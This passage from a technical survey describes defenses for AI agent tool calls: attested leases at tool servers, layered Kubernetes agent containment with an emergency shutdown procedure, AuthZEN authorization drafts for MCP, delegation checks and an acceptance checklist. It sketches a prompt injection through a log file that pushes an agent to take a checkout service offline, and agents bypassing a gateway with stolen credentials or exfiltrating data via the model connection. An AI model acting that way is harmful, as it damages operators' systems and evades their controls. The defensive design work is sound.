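A local check can stop a bad call early, and a second check at the tool server can confirm the call just before it runs. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo et al., 2026) uses the later check to establish which software is about to run the call, which neither the runtime nor the proxy can determine. The operator of a remote server can replace the program behind it, perhaps with an older version that has a known flaw, without changing the server's address or losing its OAuth access.

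In one design, a trusted service examines signed evidence about the server's software. An issuer then creates a short-lived token, called a lease, which names the caller's key, the expected software, the tool and the permitted arguments. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease immediately before the tool starts.

Ding and colleagues tested four kinds of ordinary task and six kinds of attack, ten times each, under five levels of checking. The full design blocked every kind of attack and completed every ordinary task. Weaker versions, including OAuth alone and a software check only at connection time, failed to block some attacks. The main experiments simulated OAuth and the evidence about the software, so they test the logic of the check more than its use in a real service.

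The provider has to install the gate and close every other path to the tool, so the shop could ask its payment provider for a gate but couldn't add one itself. The design also doesn't address prompt injection, so the shop would still need its own limits on refunds.

### Layers around a Kubernetes agent

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a layered architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes systems. The agent can connect only to DNS, a gateway and its model. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for making changes.

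Suppose an attacker plants a line in a log file that leads the agent to try to reduce the shop's checkout service to zero running copies, which would take it offline. The gateway checks the call's arguments against its policy and blocks the call. If the gateway is misconfigured, or the agent uses a stolen credential to call Kubernetes directly, a separate Kubernetes rule blocks the change.

Podala Narasimha's sample rule applies only to accounts in the section of the system reserved for agents. In the full architecture, the tool servers make the changes, using accounts in a different section, so the sample as printed would miss a bad change that came through the gateway. The architecture's list of components includes rules that match both kinds of account, so a team that copies the sample should extend it to cover the tool servers' accounts.

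The architecture also includes a way to stop an agent quickly. The operator revokes the agent's identity, ends its sessions at the gateway, cuts off its network access and shuts it down, ideally having rehearsed the procedure beforehand. Data could still leave through the connection to the model, because the agent can't work without it. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks the architecture stops or how much delay it adds, but proposes experiments to measure both.

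### Where draft standards put the check

AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation working group, has standardized the request that an enforcement point sends to a decision point. The request specifies a subject, an action, a resource and the context. According to Baran, the group completed this specification in January 2026. The specification doesn't define where the enforcement point should be.

*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) applies AuthZEN to MCP. The draft defines how to build an AuthZEN request from a tool's description and a call's arguments. A gateway can request a decision before it forwards the call, or the tool server can request one before it runs the tool. For the shop's refund, the request would identify the customer as the subject and the support agent as part of the context, and include the order number and the amount.

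If the decision is "deny", the caller receives a protocol error. Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* contrasts this with a softer signal that a client could ignore. Olivier and Baran both work for Cerbos, so most of this description comes from people with an interest in the draft's success.

None of the draft's arrangements puts a verifier inside the runtime. A runtime could send AuthZEN requests to the same decision point for its local tools, but the team would have to define how those tools' arguments map to the request. The details for MCP may change. In *Updated COAZ proposal*, Martin (2026) urged the working group not to alter MCP's schema, because the MCP community and its development kits would have to support the change.

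According to Baran, CoSAI's requirement for checks at the gateway and the final tool also covers every hop in a chain of agents. If the support agent passes a refund to the complaints agent, which calls the payment server through a proxy, the complaints agent, the proxy and the payment server each have to check the authority they receive.

CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* also calls for attenuation at every hop, and for revoking one delegation to cancel all those derived from it. The records must be linked too. CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* calls for a trace from the user or first agent through every intermediate server to the final tool, and says most deployments have nothing like it. The shop could link its records by the original token's identifier, provided every component logs it.

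### Three deployments

A local coding agent with a shell needs its verifier on the same machine. Most of the agent's actions, such as editing files and running tests, never cross a network, so a remote proxy would miss them. The developer should give the verifier its own process and account, and also confine the shell to a sandbox with limited file and network access.

Credentials for publishing code or changing servers belong in a broker outside the sandbox. The agent can then edit freely in one folder but needs the broker's approval to push code to the company's repository. If the developer always publishes by hand, the agent doesn't need those credentials or the broker.

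The support agent should use both a runtime verifier and a proxy. The runtime has the link between each customer's session and token, and its dispatcher also covers the label script. The proxy keeps the payment credential away from the runtime's plugins. The proxy can run on the same machine as the runtime if it has its own process and account.

If the runtime and the proxy both check the same refund, they can interfere with each other. If the runtime marks the call proof as used, the proxy may reject the legitimate call as a repeat. If each reserves 30 euros for the refund, the second reservation will exceed the 50-euro budget. The runtime should therefore check the signatures, expiry and arguments, but leave the budget and the record of used proofs to the proxy, because the proxy is the last check before the payment.

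A company that runs agents from several vendors should begin with a proxy, because it usually can't add a dispatcher to the vendors' software. One policy can then cover all the agents' calls to the company's systems. Each agent needs its own identity so the company can set different limits for each and stop one without stopping the rest. The company's tool servers should accept agents' calls only from the proxy and still check access to individual records.

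Calls to the vendors' built-in tools don't go through the proxy. On its own machines, the company can switch these tools off or confine them with the operating system. If an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the company can control only the data and access it gives the agent. The company should refuse write access to any agent that can't use the proxy or that must hold a permanent credential.

The company should also issue all the tokens itself at first. Mandato's model covers a single authority, and Racioppi leaves open how a proxy should handle conflicting spending limits or revocations from several organizations.

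### Acceptance checklist

Before an agent can do anything irreversible, the team should confirm each of these points by testing:

- Every path to a protected effect has a check, including paths through built-in tools, sub-agents and scripts.
- A direct call from the agent's machine to each tool server fails, even with every credential that the agent's account can read.
- The last check before execution denies a valid token when someone changes the order, the amount or the recipient beyond its limits.
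- Only one component reserves the budget and marks call proofs as used, and all copies of that component share the same records.
- No protected call runs while the check is down, and staff receive the requests that the agent can't complete.
- Revoking one agent's access stops its calls within a time that the team has set, while other agents continue to work.
- A log that the agent can't alter connects the user, the token, the exact call and the result.
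- The agent still completes a set of ordinary tasks, including a first refund to a new customer.
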